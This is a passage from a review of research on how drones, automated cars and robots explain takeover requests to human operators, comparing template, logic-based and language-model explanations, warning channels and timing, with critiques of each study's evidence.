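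Chang and colleagues then trained two versions of T5, a language model with about 220 million parameters, giving one the full record and the other only the facts that the logic had selected. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text. Using only the selected facts raised the score in all eight environments, by 9.6 to 37.4 points. The largest gain, from 27.89 to 65.25, came in the environment with the longest records.

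These gains overstate the benefit. The experts wrote the reference messages to describe the situation the logic detected, so the version with logic received the facts those messages covered. The version without logic had to infer which of up to 169 values the rules would pick. A high score therefore means the model reproduced the rules' choices, which may not be the facts a pilot needs. Each environment also had only 5 to 10 test records.

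Three annotators also counted factual errors in samples of 100 messages, some from environments the models had seen in training and some from new ones.

| Source of the messages | Missing facts, familiar | Wrong facts, familiar | Missing facts, new | Wrong facts, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T5 with the full record | 45 | 51 | 49 | 51 |
| T5 with logic | 39 | 44 | 31 | 39 |

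By this measure, the improvement is much smaller, and 44 wrong facts in 100 messages is far too many for a takeover request. The logic can limit what the model receives, but it can't stop the model from changing a distance or adding an object.

### Prompting a language model

Larger language models can write a message from instructions, without training on drone data. Feng and colleagues tested this with Vicuna-13B, a chat model from 2023. The logic had already reduced the model's input to the critical facts, although the prompt described it as raw sensor data. This left the model the easier task of putting those facts into words. Given a castle 2.5 metres away, the model wrongly wrote that the drone had collided with it.

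Vicuna scored 1.34 on BLEU with no example to follow and 17.88 with one fixed example. These scores are low partly because Vicuna tended to write long answers. The scores are also a poor guide to current models, which are much more capable.

Feng and colleagues propose using the logic again to choose the example. When the record contains a nearby castle, the system finds a training record that matched the same rule, such as one with a gravestone 3 metres away, and puts that record and its message into the prompt. It also adds trained numerical inputs for each kind of reading but leaves the language model unchanged. The best model, a version of LED (which is designed for long documents), scored more than 90 on BLEU.

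Two annotators checked 166 messages from each version for statements that contradicted the data. With a fixed example, 37.65 percent of LED's messages contained a contradiction, compared with 11.15 percent with the full method. Choosing a matching example didn't always help by itself. For Flan-T5, another model, it raised the share from 27.11 to 37.65 percent, and this version often miscopied long names such as "bell-shaped statue". LED also regularly left out whether the pilot was experienced, which counts against it in the evaluation, although most pilots wouldn't mind the omission.

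One contradiction in every nine messages is still too many, and this system may not need a language model at all. An engineer could write a sentence for each of the 17 combinations, with gaps for the object and the distance. A sentence such as "There is a [tree] in the flight path, [0.3] metres away" can be wrong only if the data are wrong. The messages would sound repetitive, and a situation that matched five rules would produce five sentences, but the system could limit each message to the two most urgent.

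### Learning the reasons from an expert

To write rules, someone must know how the machine makes its decisions. Companies may keep that secret, and if the machine runs on a neural network, even its developers may not know. Someone can instead ask an experienced operator what the machine seems to be doing.

*Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that explains in words what an autonomous underwater vehicle is doing. An expert watched recordings of missions and explained the vehicle's behaviour aloud, and the researchers arranged these explanations in a decision tree. When an operator asks, for example, why the vehicle is spiralling up, the program compares the tree with the mission so far to find the possible reasons. It labels the confidence in each reason as high if it is above 80 percent, medium if it is between 40 and 80, and low if it is below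 40, then fills in a template to produce the answer. The researchers chose templates because their customers, including the military and energy companies, prefer wording that doesn't vary.

They tested three styles of explanation on 21 people who worked with such vehicles, seven per style. One group read several detailed reasons, for example that the vehicle was getting a GPS fix before a survey so that it would collect better data. Another read only the most likely reason, also in detail. The last group read several reasons in brief, such as "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix".

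People who read the brief list rated the explanations' contribution to their understanding highest, at an average of 5.86 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.31 for several detailed reasons and 5.00 for one detailed reason. Participants were rating their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they had understood correctly. They were also experts who could fill in the details themselves. A newcomer might need to be told why a vehicle would surface for a GPS fix.

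In one of the videos, the operator asked the same question twice, and by the second time new data had made a different reason more likely. People given the full list had already seen both reasons, but to people given only one reason, the system seemed to have changed its mind.

The decision tree takes an expert a few hours to build, and looking up a reason in it is almost instant. But the expert has only watched the vehicle from outside. If the expert misunderstands why the vehicle surfaces, the explanation won't be *faithful*, the usual term for an explanation that names the causes that actually produced the behaviour. Other operators will still find it convincing, because they probably share the misunderstanding.

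### Learning the reasons from behaviour

A program can also learn the tree from the machine's logs. In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues trained a *surrogate model*, a simple model that imitates a more complicated one. They recorded 5,056 moments from ten simulated missions of autonomous boats. Each record included five facts, such as the current objective and whether the boat had found an obstacle, and which of six behaviours the boat chose. The model learned to predict the behaviour from the facts, and the facts that most influenced its prediction became the explanation.

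The model was correct about 90 percent of the time in simulation and 99 percent of the time in a trial with real boats on the Charles River in Boston. The trial was an easier test because the boats never had to hold their position, one of the behaviours the model had confused with others in simulation.

Predicting what a boat does is also easier than identifying why. In one case, the boat had already begun a survey, but one of the five facts didn't reflect this, and the system gave a false explanation. The model had used three facts to make its wrong prediction, but Shapley values, a standard method for dividing responsibility among inputs, attributed the prediction to only one of them. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that the boat's software was using some internal state that the logs didn't contain. If so, no model trained on those logs could have identified the real cause.

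### Choosing the words that lead to the right action

None of these methods takes into account how the listener will interpret the sentence. In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (2014), Tellex, Knepper and colleagues start from the help a robot needs and search for the request most likely to produce it. Their robots assemble furniture and ask a person for specific help when they get stuck, for example because they can't reach a table leg. In simplified form, the robot chooses the sentence

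s* = argmax P(a | s)

where a is the action the robot needs, s is a possible sentence, and P(a | s) is the probability that a person who hears s will perform a. The term "argmax" means that the robot picks the sentence with the highest probability. To estimate it, the robot uses a model of language understanding in reverse. The model scores how well each possible action fits the sentence, and the robot divides the score of the intended action by the total for all of them:

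P(a | s) = score(a, s) / Σ score(a′, s)

The division gives ambiguous requests a lower probability. "Hand me the white leg" fits the intended action, but if two white legs are within reach, it fits the wrong one equally well and gets a probability of one half. "Hand me the white leg that is on the black table" is longer but leaves one possibility. In an online evaluation and a study with people helping the robots, Tellex and colleagues found that requests chosen this way led to more effective help than fixed ones.

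A drone could choose its explanation in the same way. Suppose the right action is to descend, and a model of controllers predicts that half of them will do so after hearing "Strong wind" and 80 percent after hearing "Strong wind at this altitude". The drone should use the longer sentence. This method would directly aim to prevent wrong manoeuvres, but it is demanding. The drone must be able to identify the right action, and it needs a good model of what people do after hearing each sentence. For takeovers, building that model would probably require experiments with many controllers. The search also takes longer with every sentence and action added.

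### Asking when several actions remain possible

A robot can use its uncertainty about the right action to determine what to ask a person. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this. A language model generates several possible next actions and assigns each a probability. The robot then uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method, to decide which of these actions to keep as plausible options.

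The method needs a set of earlier situations in which people have marked the correct action. For each, the researchers calculate a score of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct action. A high score means that the model did badly. Suppose there are 99 situations and the robot may miss the correct action in at most 10 percent of new ones. The researchers sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th, since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score, q, is 0.75, then the robot keeps every action for which

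p ≥ 1 − q = 0.25

If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks.

For example, a delivery drone that can't reach its usual landing place might give the roof a probability of 0.45, the car park 0.35, returning to base 0.15 and hovering 0.05. Only the roof and the car park pass the threshold, so the operator gets a short question about those two instead of a list of all four options: "Should the drone land on the roof or in the car park?"

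The 10 percent limit is guaranteed on average, even if the model's probabilities are badly off, as long as new situations resemble the earlier ones. A drone that calibrated its threshold in calm weather has no such guarantee in a storm. The guarantee also assumes that the list of suggestions includes the correct action or an option such as "none of these". The question doesn't explain why the drone can't use its usual landing place, which the operator may need to know to choose between the roof and the car park. The calculation is a simple comparison, so nearly all the waiting time comes from the language model.

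### Explanations written by newer models

Language models can answer questions that no template covers. In *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues (2024) trained three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, to explain the behaviour of simulated boats and underwater vehicles. The models explained what caused the current behaviour and answered contrastive questions ("Why doesn't it continue the survey?") and counterfactual ones ("What if its return is cancelled?"). The best of them, Mistral-7B, scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure of whether it referred correctly to things such as speed, heading and obstacles. But another language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, wrote the explanations used for training. Mistral therefore learned to give plausible reasons like those GPT-3.5 wrote, which aren't necessarily the ones in the vehicle's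 software.

In a study with 21 people, mostly familiar with autonomous vehicles, participants watched missions and answered questions with three possible answers.

| Type of explanation | All questions | Vehicle's internal state | Positions and surroundings | Reasons for decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 76% | 68% | 47% | 100% |
| Contrastive | 70% | 36% | 78% | 76% |
| Counterfactual | 60% | 56% | 77% | 55% |

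Gavriilidis and colleagues conclude that all three types of explanation improved situation awareness, because participants scored above the 33 percent expected from random guessing. That baseline is too low, since participants could also learn from the video, and nobody watched it without explanations. Comparing the types is more informative. Causal explanations were best for understanding decisions and worst for knowing where things were, so an operator who is given only the reason for a takeover request may still not know where things are. The types also differed in presentation, with causal explanations shown as captions and the others shown when participants selected a question.

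The same people chose explanations from expert-written templates 70 percent of the time and the language model's 15 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, they chose all of the explanations or none. These figures overstate the preference for templates, because each set contained two template explanations and only one from the model. People picking one of the three at random would have chosen a template two-thirds of the time. Excluding the "all" and "none" responses, people chose templates 82 percent of the time, so they still showed some preference for them.

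Templates also save time. The causal explanations in the training data average about 42 tokens (words or parts of words). A model that produces 50 tokens per second would need more than 0.8 seconds to write an explanation of that length, which is nearly a third of the average driver's takeover time. A system could reduce the wait by starting to speak before the sentence is complete, but then it couldn't check the whole sentence before speaking.

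Models that take images as well as text can try to explain a failure from what the camera shows, without a sensor record. For *AHA* (2025), Duan and colleagues trained such a model on failed attempts by robot arms to handle objects. They produced the failures in simulation by altering successful attempts, for example by leaving out a rotation or choosing the wrong object. The researchers therefore know the true cause of every failure in the training data, but the model learns the kinds of failure that someone thought of simulating. A camera picture wouldn't help much with the drone in the wind, because it would show the mountain but not the wind.

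### When the system doesn't know why it is failing

A system can give the reason for its request only if one of its components has detected that reason. The underwater robot in *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments* has a component that detects failures and reports their type (such as hardware, battery or localisation), the risk to the mission, and details such as a water leak. That report is easy to turn into a sentence. But a fault in the detector, or one that nobody built a detector for, produces no report.

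When a system has no information about a failure, the result depends on the method. The drone's logic produces either no justification or one for another danger that happens to be present. A decision tree always gives an answer because every path through it ends in one, and a language model usually gives a fluent reason whether or not it has evidence. Both can therefore give a confident explanation that is wrong, which can do more harm than giving none.

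A measure of uncertainty helps with part of this. Omeiza and colleagues calculate the *entropy* of the training examples at the end of the path that the tree followed:

S = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of examples with each action. If the car stopped in 95 percent of them and moved in 5 percent, the entropy is 0.29 bits. If the examples are evenly split, it is 1 bit, the maximum for two actions, and the system should present its explanation as a guess. But the entropy measures doubt about which action goes with the facts. It can be zero when the tree predicts the action perfectly for the wrong reason.

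For a failure with several possible causes, the brief list of reasons with confidence levels is probably the best format available. However, *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018), a shorter paper on the same underwater system, reports informal feedback that words like "likely" and "probable" may reduce operators' confidence in the system, and so may not suit high-risk situations. That could be a reason to express the uncertainty in different words, but not to leave it out.

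If the system can't identify a plausible cause, it can still report what it has measured. For the drone in the wind, that might be "The drone is unstable, cause unknown". The controller would have to find the cause among the ten icons, but the message wouldn't wrongly direct their attention to the mountain.

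## Should the explanation be spoken, written or shown?

A system can deliver its explanation through sound, sight or touch, and researchers call this sensory channel the message's *modality*. For the drone in the wind, the system could sound a tone, speak the explanation, print it on the screen, highlight the wind and altitude icons, draw over the camera picture or vibrate the operator's seat. Experiments with drivers give good reasons to use sound to get a person's attention, but much weaker guidance on how to deliver the reason for the request.

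| Channel | What it does well | What it does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Reaches someone who is looking elsewhere | Gives no reason |
| Speech | Gives a reason and leaves the eyes free | Takes seconds and has a fixed order |
| Text | Stays on the screen for rereading | Draws the eyes away from the scene |
| Icon or highlight | Points to one reading among many | Doesn't explain why the reading matters |
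| Graphic over the scene | Shows where a hazard is | Can't easily show a cause that has no location |
| Vibration | Reaches someone who is looking away or wearing headphones | Is easy to misunderstand |

### Getting the operator's attention

In *The Effect of Urgency of Take-Over Requests During Highly Automated Driving* (Naujoks, Mai and Neukum, 2014), 16 drivers read magazine articles while a simulated car drove itself through dense motorway traffic at 50 km/h. The car requested a takeover when the lane markings ended, when roadworks shifted them, and once on a curve for no obvious reason. For half of the drivers, the request to put their hands on the wheel was only an icon flashing on a screen in the centre console. The other half also heard a one-second tone.

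Drivers took 6.19 seconds on average to put their hands on the wheel with the icon alone and 2.29 seconds when they also heard the tone. The medians were almost identical, at 2.04 and 1.99 seconds, so the tone reduced the average by preventing very long delays. The 95th percentile was 20.95 seconds with the icon alone, in which a car at that speed travels about 290 metres, and 5.57 seconds with the tone. Drivers who heard the tone also strayed about half as far from the centre of the lane.

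The experiment was small, with only 43 usable takeovers, and Naujoks and colleagues point out that a windscreen display might have caught the drivers' attention better than one in the console. Still, no written or drawn explanation can help an operator who hasn't looked at it yet.

Vibration doesn't seem to be a full substitute for sound. In *Research on Multimodal Human-Machine Interface for Takeover Request of Automated Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and Cui, 2025), 30 drivers watched a television series on a phone while a simulated car drove at 50 km/h. The car asked them to take over 7 seconds before it would hit something, such as a pedestrian or a crashed car. Each driver experienced four combinations of a red message on the dashboard, a spoken instruction and a vibrating seat back. Reaction time ran until the driver had looked up and begun to act.

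| Channels | Mean reaction time | Failed takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Screen, speech and vibration | 0.99 s | 1 of 29 |
| Screen and speech | 1.43 s | 2 of 28 |
| Speech and vibration | 1.54 s | 2 of 29 |
| Screen and vibration | 2.82 s | 8 of 28 |

The combination without sound was clearly the worst, even though it still gave drivers two signals. Wang and colleagues also report that the type of prompt affected how hard drivers braked, and suggest that vibration makes them brake more urgently. Their statistics don't support this, because the test statistic they report, F(3,110) = 0.661, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.58, not the 0.011 they give.

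In *Take-over requests in highly automated driving*, a survey of 1,692 people, the most popular choice was several channels at once for urgent situations and sound alone for less urgent ones. Respondents heard recordings of the sounds but only saw illustrations of the vibrations, so their opinions of vibration are less informative.

The best channel may also depend on the operator's secondary task. In *Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA*, Pakdamanian, Kraus and colleagues (2022) notified drivers about 40 seconds before each takeover request. On one drive, the notice was always a voice asking them to pay attention. On the other, the channel depended on what they were doing. Drivers playing a phone game got a text message, those watching a film felt the seat vibrate, those reading a book heard the voice, and those talking to a passenger saw a message on the windscreen.

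Drivers took over faster and kept better control of the car when the notice matched their task. But the analysis treats 452 takeovers by 19 people largely as separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Drivers who were reading also heard the voice on both drives, so the experiment compares channels for only three of the four tasks.

Five drivers disliked the vibration because they couldn't tell where to direct their attention. Some praised the text message for appearing where they were already looking, but others found it disruptive, and one complained about having to read it while watching the road. Many called the voice robotic, but several said it brought their attention back immediately. Drivers also said they needed to know why they had received a warning, and none of the four channels included a reason.

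Vibration can convey a little more information if its position has a meaning. General Motors researchers used a seat that vibrated in different places to show where other vehicles were approaching from behind. Drivers took over faster and were more satisfied when they had the seat than when they didn't. The seat can direct a driver's attention to the left mirror, but it can't indicate that a sensor has failed.

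### When a voice works only as an alarm

A spoken takeover request can both get attention and give a reason, but operators may respond to the voice before they have heard the words.

*Using Multimodal Displays to Signify Critical Handovers of Control to Distracted Autonomous Car Drivers* (Politis, Brewster and Pollick, 2017) compared wordless warnings with verbal ones. Twenty drivers played a memory game on a tablet until the simulated car's automation failed, just as the car in front braked. The wordless warnings were 1.5 seconds of rapid beeps, flashing red circles or vibrations on the wrist. The verbal ones used the words "Danger! Collision imminent. You have control!", spoken urgently by an actor in 2.7 seconds, shown as red text or turned into a vibration based on the speech. The study tested every combination of sound, sight and touch, delivered from either the simulator or the tablet,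 for a total of 28 warnings.

Drivers handled the takeover better with wordless warnings that included sound, and with warnings that came from the tablet. The tablet's benefit fits the researchers' earlier experiment, *Language-based multimodal displays for the handover of control in autonomous cars* (2015). In that study, drivers looking at a game often missed visual warnings on the simulator's screen, and some didn't realise they had control. A designer should therefore put a visual request on the device the operator is using, if the system has access to it.

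The advantage of wordless warnings is weak evidence against explanations, because the spoken sentence explained very little. It mentioned a collision, but not what the car was about to hit or what had failed, and "Danger!" only alerts the driver, as a beep would. The experiment shows that words are a poor way to sound an alarm. Politis and colleagues also cite their own earlier comparison, in which people recognised wordless warnings faster than spoken ones when nothing critical was happening, but reacted equally fast to both during a critical event.

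Drivers in the experiment by Wang and colleagues probably also treated the voice as an alarm. It spoke three Chinese characters per second, and in the conditions with speech, drivers reacted after 0.99 to 1.54 seconds on average. By then they had heard only three to five characters of an instruction to take over the vehicle immediately. If the voice had given a reason instead, many drivers would have started to act before hearing it.

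*Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which a few participants waited for a warning sound to finish before they took over, which led to a crash in the simulator. An operator who expects an explanation may have even more reason to wait.

Both problems are smaller if the request starts with a short tone and the reason follows in speech. The operator can look up and reach for the controls while listening, if they know they can act before the sentence ends. The most useful word should come early. "Wind too strong at this altitude" gives the drone controller the cause in the first word, while "The drone has become unstable because of strong wind" leaves it until the end.

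Writing has advantages when there is no hurry. A software agent asking to delete a folder should give the folder's exact name and location in text, because long names are hard to check by ear. The user can also reread the request later.

### Letting the operator ask for more

A listener can't skip a sentence they don't need. A driver who has already seen the roadworks still has to listen to "Roadworks ahead" before hearing which lane is closed. The system could give only the most important information and let the driver ask for the rest.

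*Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) tested this with 30 drivers in a simulator, using small humanoid robots as the car's voice. On the first drive, a robot told them what was happening or what to do, and then why. On the second drive, a different robot gave only the first part, and drivers could say "more information" up to twice for each event.

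Takeover time didn't differ between the two robots (p = 0.91). But the researchers started timing only after the robot had finished asking the driver to take over, so the measure leaves out the time drivers spent listening. A longer message could therefore have delayed the takeover without affecting the result.

Of the 30 drivers, 21 asked at least once, but only three asked about all five events. Eighteen preferred to hear everything at once, partly because asking takes time, and some thought asking could be dangerous during a takeover. The other 12 preferred the short version, which they found less distracting. Drivers also reported that the short version took more effort because they had to find the missing information themselves.

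Every driver heard the full explanations first, because Taylor and colleagues wanted them to know what they could ask for. This order makes the comparison hard to interpret. By the second drive, the drivers had practised taking over and had a good idea of what the robot might add, so they had less reason to ask.

Text lets the operator choose how much to take in without having to ask the system for more. The system could speak only what determines the action and leave the details on the screen. For the drone, the voice would mention the wind and the altitude, and the screen would show the wind speed and how much the wind had risen. The operator could read the numbers if they had a few seconds to spare and ignore them otherwise.

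### Showing where the hazard is

Describing a location in words is slow. "There is a person behind the second parked van on the right" takes several seconds to say, and the driver then has to find the van. An outline around the person shows the location at once. Displays that place graphics over the real scene, for example on a windscreen, are known as *augmented reality*.

An early takeover design by Lorenz, Kerschbaum and Schumann (2014) marks a corridor on the road, either in red where the driver should not go or in green where it is safe to drive. This gives the driver an instruction or a list of options more than a reason. It helps the driver choose a lane but doesn't show whether the obstacle is debris or a broken-down car.

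Colley and colleagues tested four displays, each with and without speech, on 225 people who watched a one-minute video online. In the video, an automated car approached roadworks and requested a takeover 11 seconds before the end. The least detailed display showed only that a takeover was necessary and how much time was left. The second added the reason. The third replaced the reason with information such as the speed limit and the positions of other vehicles, and the fourth also highlighted relevant objects in the scene, using simulated augmented reality. Another group saw no request.

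Afterwards, participants answered four questions about what they had seen: how many people were at the roadworks, what the speed limit was, whether the car had overtaken a truck, and what colour the vehicle in front was. The table gives the average number of correct answers for each group of about 25 people.

| Version | Without speech | With speech |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover request only | 1.16 | 1.12 |
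| Request and reason | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Speed limit, distances and other vehicles | 1.72 | 1.40 |
| The same with highlighted objects | 1.72 | 1.84 |
| No request | 1.72 | — |

The paper claims that adding speech significantly reduced the information people took in, but it doesn't report a test of that difference. The averages are nearly the same, at 1.44 for the four versions without speech and 1.39 for the four with it. All eight versions included a warning sound, so the experiment doesn't compare sound with silence. Speech is also most useful to someone who is looking at something else, but participants were told to watch the whole journey attentively.

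The highlights look better than the plain requests, but people who saw no request did as well as those who saw highlights without speech. The simplest explanation is that the plain requests drew attention away from the road, while the detailed ones made up for this by showing some of the answers. Only 2 of the 25 people who saw the written reason knew the speed limit, compared with 16 of the 25 who had the limit on the display without speech. Knowing the colour of the car in front is also of little use in a takeover, and a driver who missed it because they were sensibly looking at the lane closure would lose a point.

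Colley and colleagues raise a more basic problem with detailed displays. To highlight the right objects, the car has to recognise them and locate them precisely, but a car with all the relevant information might not need to hand over control. They suggest directing the driver's attention to an important area, such as a mirror, which requires less precision. Words can also be usefully vague. When the car can't identify what it has detected, "Something may be blocking the right lane" conveys that uncertainty, while a sharp outline around the wrong object would look the same as one drawn from a reliable detection.

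The drone's problem is hard to draw because wind isn't visible in the picture. The system could draw a line showing where the drone is drifting, which would help the controller predict what will happen. Highlighting the wind and altitude icons would direct the controller to the right readings. But neither graphic clearly shows that the wind is strong *at this altitude*, which makes descending a better choice than climbing, whereas a short phrase can easily explain this.

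Combining speech with highlights therefore suits this case well. Gundappa and colleagues chose this combination for their drone, although timing the highlights to match the spoken words made responses slower and no more accurate. None of the driving experiments described here gave one group a reason in words and another the same reason as a picture, so they can't show which is better for understanding a cause. The main reason to use words for causes and graphics for locations is what each can express.

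### When one operator has several vehicles

If a controller supervises six drones and number 4 is the one in the wind, the message has to include three more things than it would for an operator with one drone: which drone needs help, how soon, and whether the other five can manage without the controller in the meantime.

A spoken explanation should start with the drone's name, as in "Drone 4, strong wind at this altitude". If the reason came first, the controller would have to remember it before knowing which drone it applied to. The same number should appear on the drone's camera picture, map symbol and controls, so that the controller doesn't make drone 3 descend by mistake. Switching to drone 4's picture automatically would save a step but be dangerous if the controller was steering another drone by hand. In that case, the system should offer the picture and wait for the controller to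 accept.

Urgency is easiest to compare as time remaining. For example, drone 2 might call first because it can't find its landing place, though it has ten minutes of battery left. Two seconds later, drone 4 calls with 20 seconds until it drifts into the mountain. If the screen lists requests in order of arrival, the controller will probably start with drone 2. Handling that request might take 17 seconds, the total that Gundappa and colleagues allowed. Drone 4 would then have 5 seconds left, and a 3.2-second spoken explanation would use up most of them. Sorting the list by time remaining would put drone 4 at the top.

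Speech works poorly when requests overlap, as they do in this example. Two spoken messages at once are hard to follow, and if the second waits for the first to finish, the more urgent one may be late. Text and icons can show both requests at once. The system should probably speak only the most urgent request, interrupting a less urgent message if necessary, and leave the others on the screen. A distinct tone could signal to the controller that a new request is more urgent than the one they are working on.

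The system can show all the readings for the drone that is calling and only a brief status and time remaining for the others, such as "hovering", "continuing" or "decision in 10 minutes". Ten icons for each of the six drones would make 60, and the controller would have to search through them for the two that matter. When the controller has finished with drone 4, the display should also highlight anything that changed on the other five, because the controller will have lost track of them.

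## When should the explanation come, and how long can it be?

An explanation can come well before the takeover request, with it, just after the operator has taken control, or once the event is over. Waiting lets the system collect more data and explain the situation more accurately, but leaves the operator less time to use the explanation. Experiments provide fairly good evidence for warning people early, but much less evidence that the warning needs to include a reason.

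### How many words fit into a takeover?

Suppose an operator listens to the whole explanation before doing anything else. They then still have to look at the situation, choose a response and carry it out. They will finish in time only if

n / r + t ≤ B

where n is the number of words, r is the speaking rate in words per second, t is the time the operator needs to look, decide and act, and B is the time budget. The longest explanation that fits therefore has r × (B − t) words.

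An explanation from the simulator experiment by Wiehr and colleagues shows how quickly the time runs out. The car warned the driver about an erratic red car ahead that had changed lanes three times in the last 10 seconds. It added that the other driver might be ill or drunk, and that the participant had to take over before a construction zone. The English version has 35 words. At 160 words per minute, it takes about 13 seconds to say. The synthetic voice in the drone study by Gundappa and colleagues was faster, with 12 words in 3.2 seconds, and at that rate the message takes about 9 seconds. Participants had 15 seconds between the request and the construction zone, so an explanation that began with the request would leave them only 2 to 6 seconds for everything else. (They heard the message in German, so its actual length may have been somewhat different.)

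The next table applies the formula to other time budgets, with t set to 8 seconds, about the time a driver needs to get into position and confirm the takeover.

| Time budget | Words that fit at 160 per minute | Words that fit at the drone voice's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 0 | 0 |
| 10 s | 5 | 7 |
| 15 s | 18 | 26 |
| 30 s | 58 | 82 |

These limits are stricter than they need to be, because people can get ready to drive while they listen. They only need to hear the part of the explanation that affects their choice of action before they choose. In the 35-word message, the driver hears about the erratic red car within the first seven words, after 2 to 3 seconds. The other 28 words add the lane changes, a guess about the other driver's health and an instruction that the takeover signal has already given. "Erratic car ahead" would take about one second to say.

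### Is it the explanation that helps, or the early warning?

Wiehr and colleagues tested the timing and the explanation together. They had 23 people, aged 21 to 29, play a number puzzle on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself through a city. Each participant went through four takeovers, one for each version of the request. Every takeover happened near a construction zone and involved another hazard, such as a truck with an unsecured load or a slow driver who braked suddenly.

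The takeover request was always a beep, 15 seconds before the critical point. In one version, participants heard only the beep, and in another, the explanation followed it. In the other two, a voice also spoke 30 seconds before the critical point. It gave either a general notice, which asked the driver to watch the road and said a request would come in 15 seconds, or a notice with the explanation. Participants rated their workload after each takeover, including how much time pressure they felt, and ranked the four versions at the end.

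| What the driver heard | Mean rank (1 is best) | Felt time pressure (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Beep, then explanation | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Notice, then beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Notice with explanation, then beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

The experiment supports giving early notice more clearly than it supports adding an explanation. Thirteen people ranked the notice with an explanation first, while nobody ranked the beep alone first and 16 ranked it last. Most of that difference comes from the notice. Adding the general notice to the beep improved the mean rank by 1.74 (p < .001). Adding an explanation to the beep improved it by 0.78, which wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Adding an explanation to the notice improved it by only 0.17, which could easily be chance (p = .648).

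The ratings of time pressure suggest that adding an explanation to the notice may even have made drivers feel more rushed. Drivers who heard both felt almost as rushed as those who got no notice at all. Only the notice without an explanation had a noticeably lower average. Wiehr and colleagues conclude that drivers felt most rushed with the beep alone, but that average is close to two of the other three.

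One possible reason is the message's length. Eight participants said that the notice with an explanation took too long or contained too much information. The English versions of the general notice and the explanation total 50 words. If the voice spoke both in full at 160 words per minute, it would have taken nearly 19 seconds and still been talking when the beep sounded. This reading is tentative because time pressure was the only rating that differed between the versions, and the overall test across all the workload and trust scales was not significant (p = .422).

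Participants' comments are also evidence against starting a long explanation at the moment of the request. One understood from the beep that they had to take over, then forgot because the explanation distracted them. Another liked the general notice best because it let them form their own idea of the situation. They could do this because all the hazards were visible on the road.

The experiment has two larger limitations. Wiehr and colleagues report what people preferred but not their takeover times, so the version people liked may not have made them faster or safer. The researchers had calculated that they needed 48 participants but had tested only 23 when the pandemic closed their university. With so few people, they could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the explanation.

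An earlier experiment that Wiehr and colleagues cite provides better evidence for presenting content early. Drivers who received an early spoken and visual message about a suitable manoeuvre responded faster and kept a greater time margin to the obstacle. However, the message told them what to do without explaining why.

### What drivers do with an early warning

An early warning can change drivers' behaviour even if it contains no words. Van der Heiden, Iqbal and Janssen (2017) tested this with 24 drivers in a simulator in *Priming Drivers before Handover in Semi-Autonomous Cars*. While the car drove itself along a country road, the drivers on each drive transcribed a video lecture, entered events in a phone calendar, or had no other task. A voice always announced "Automation disabled" one second before they got control. On two-thirds of the drives, beeps also began 20 seconds before this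 announcement, either in three short bursts or as a pulse that sped up.

During those 20 seconds, drivers who were using the phone looked at the road 23 percent of the time without beeps, 49 percent with the bursts and 54 percent with the quickening pulse. They also stopped using the phone sooner with the beeps. Drivers took longer than 0.6 seconds to brake or steer in 9 of the 48 takeovers without beeps, 5 of the 48 with the bursts and 2 of the 48 with the pulse.

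The evidence that the takeovers became safer is weaker. Van der Heiden and colleagues found unsafe driving, such as speeding or leaving the road, after 13 of 96 takeovers without the beeps, 13 with the bursts and 8 with the pulse. These numbers are too small to show much. Of the 34 unsafe cases, 23 happened when a dog ran into the road. The beeps could start 20 seconds earlier only because the researchers had scripted the dog, which a real car could not predict that far ahead.

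The beeps also had a drawback. Before they began, drivers who could rely on them looked at the road only 4 or 5 percent of the time while using the phone, compared with 9 percent for drivers who knew they would get no early warning. If the system failed to detect a hazard, the drivers who expected a warning would be less likely to notice it themselves.

Van der Heiden and colleagues chose 20 seconds partly because earlier research had found that a task can keep distracting a driver for up to 27 seconds after it ends. They doubt that a warning several minutes ahead would make sense, because the driver would look up and find nothing to prepare for. This is a good objection to an early tone, but it is weaker against an early sentence, because a driver who hears "You will need to drive in three minutes, at the roadworks" can finish an email first, even though the road still looks clear. In *Preparing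 Drivers for Planned Control Transitions in Automated Cars*, Holländer and Pfleging studied planned takeovers of this kind, which the car announced with a countdown or a dynamic bar.

### How long should the gap be?

A *two-stage warning* is a request for attention followed by a request for action. Zhang and colleagues tested such warnings with 32 young drivers, who played Tetris on a phone while a simulated car travelled at 100 km/h. The drivers first heard "attention please" and then, 7 seconds before they would reach an obstacle, "take over please". The gap between the two messages was 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds.

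Drivers took over fastest when the gap between the two messages was 5 or 7 seconds, at 1.15 and 1.25 seconds after the second message, compared with 1.52 seconds when the gap was 3 or 9 seconds. The 3-second gap gave them too little time to prepare. On average, they put their hands on the wheel 3.3 seconds after the first message, when the second had already begun, and they rated their awareness of the situation lowest. With the 9-second gap, they had their hands on the wheel more than 3 seconds before they needed to, and they rated the gap as too long. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their attention had wandered again.

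The differences between the gaps are small, less than half a second. Nobody hit an obstacle, and drivers manoeuvred about equally hard whatever the gap. The obstacles were stationary and there was no other traffic, so drivers had little to find out.

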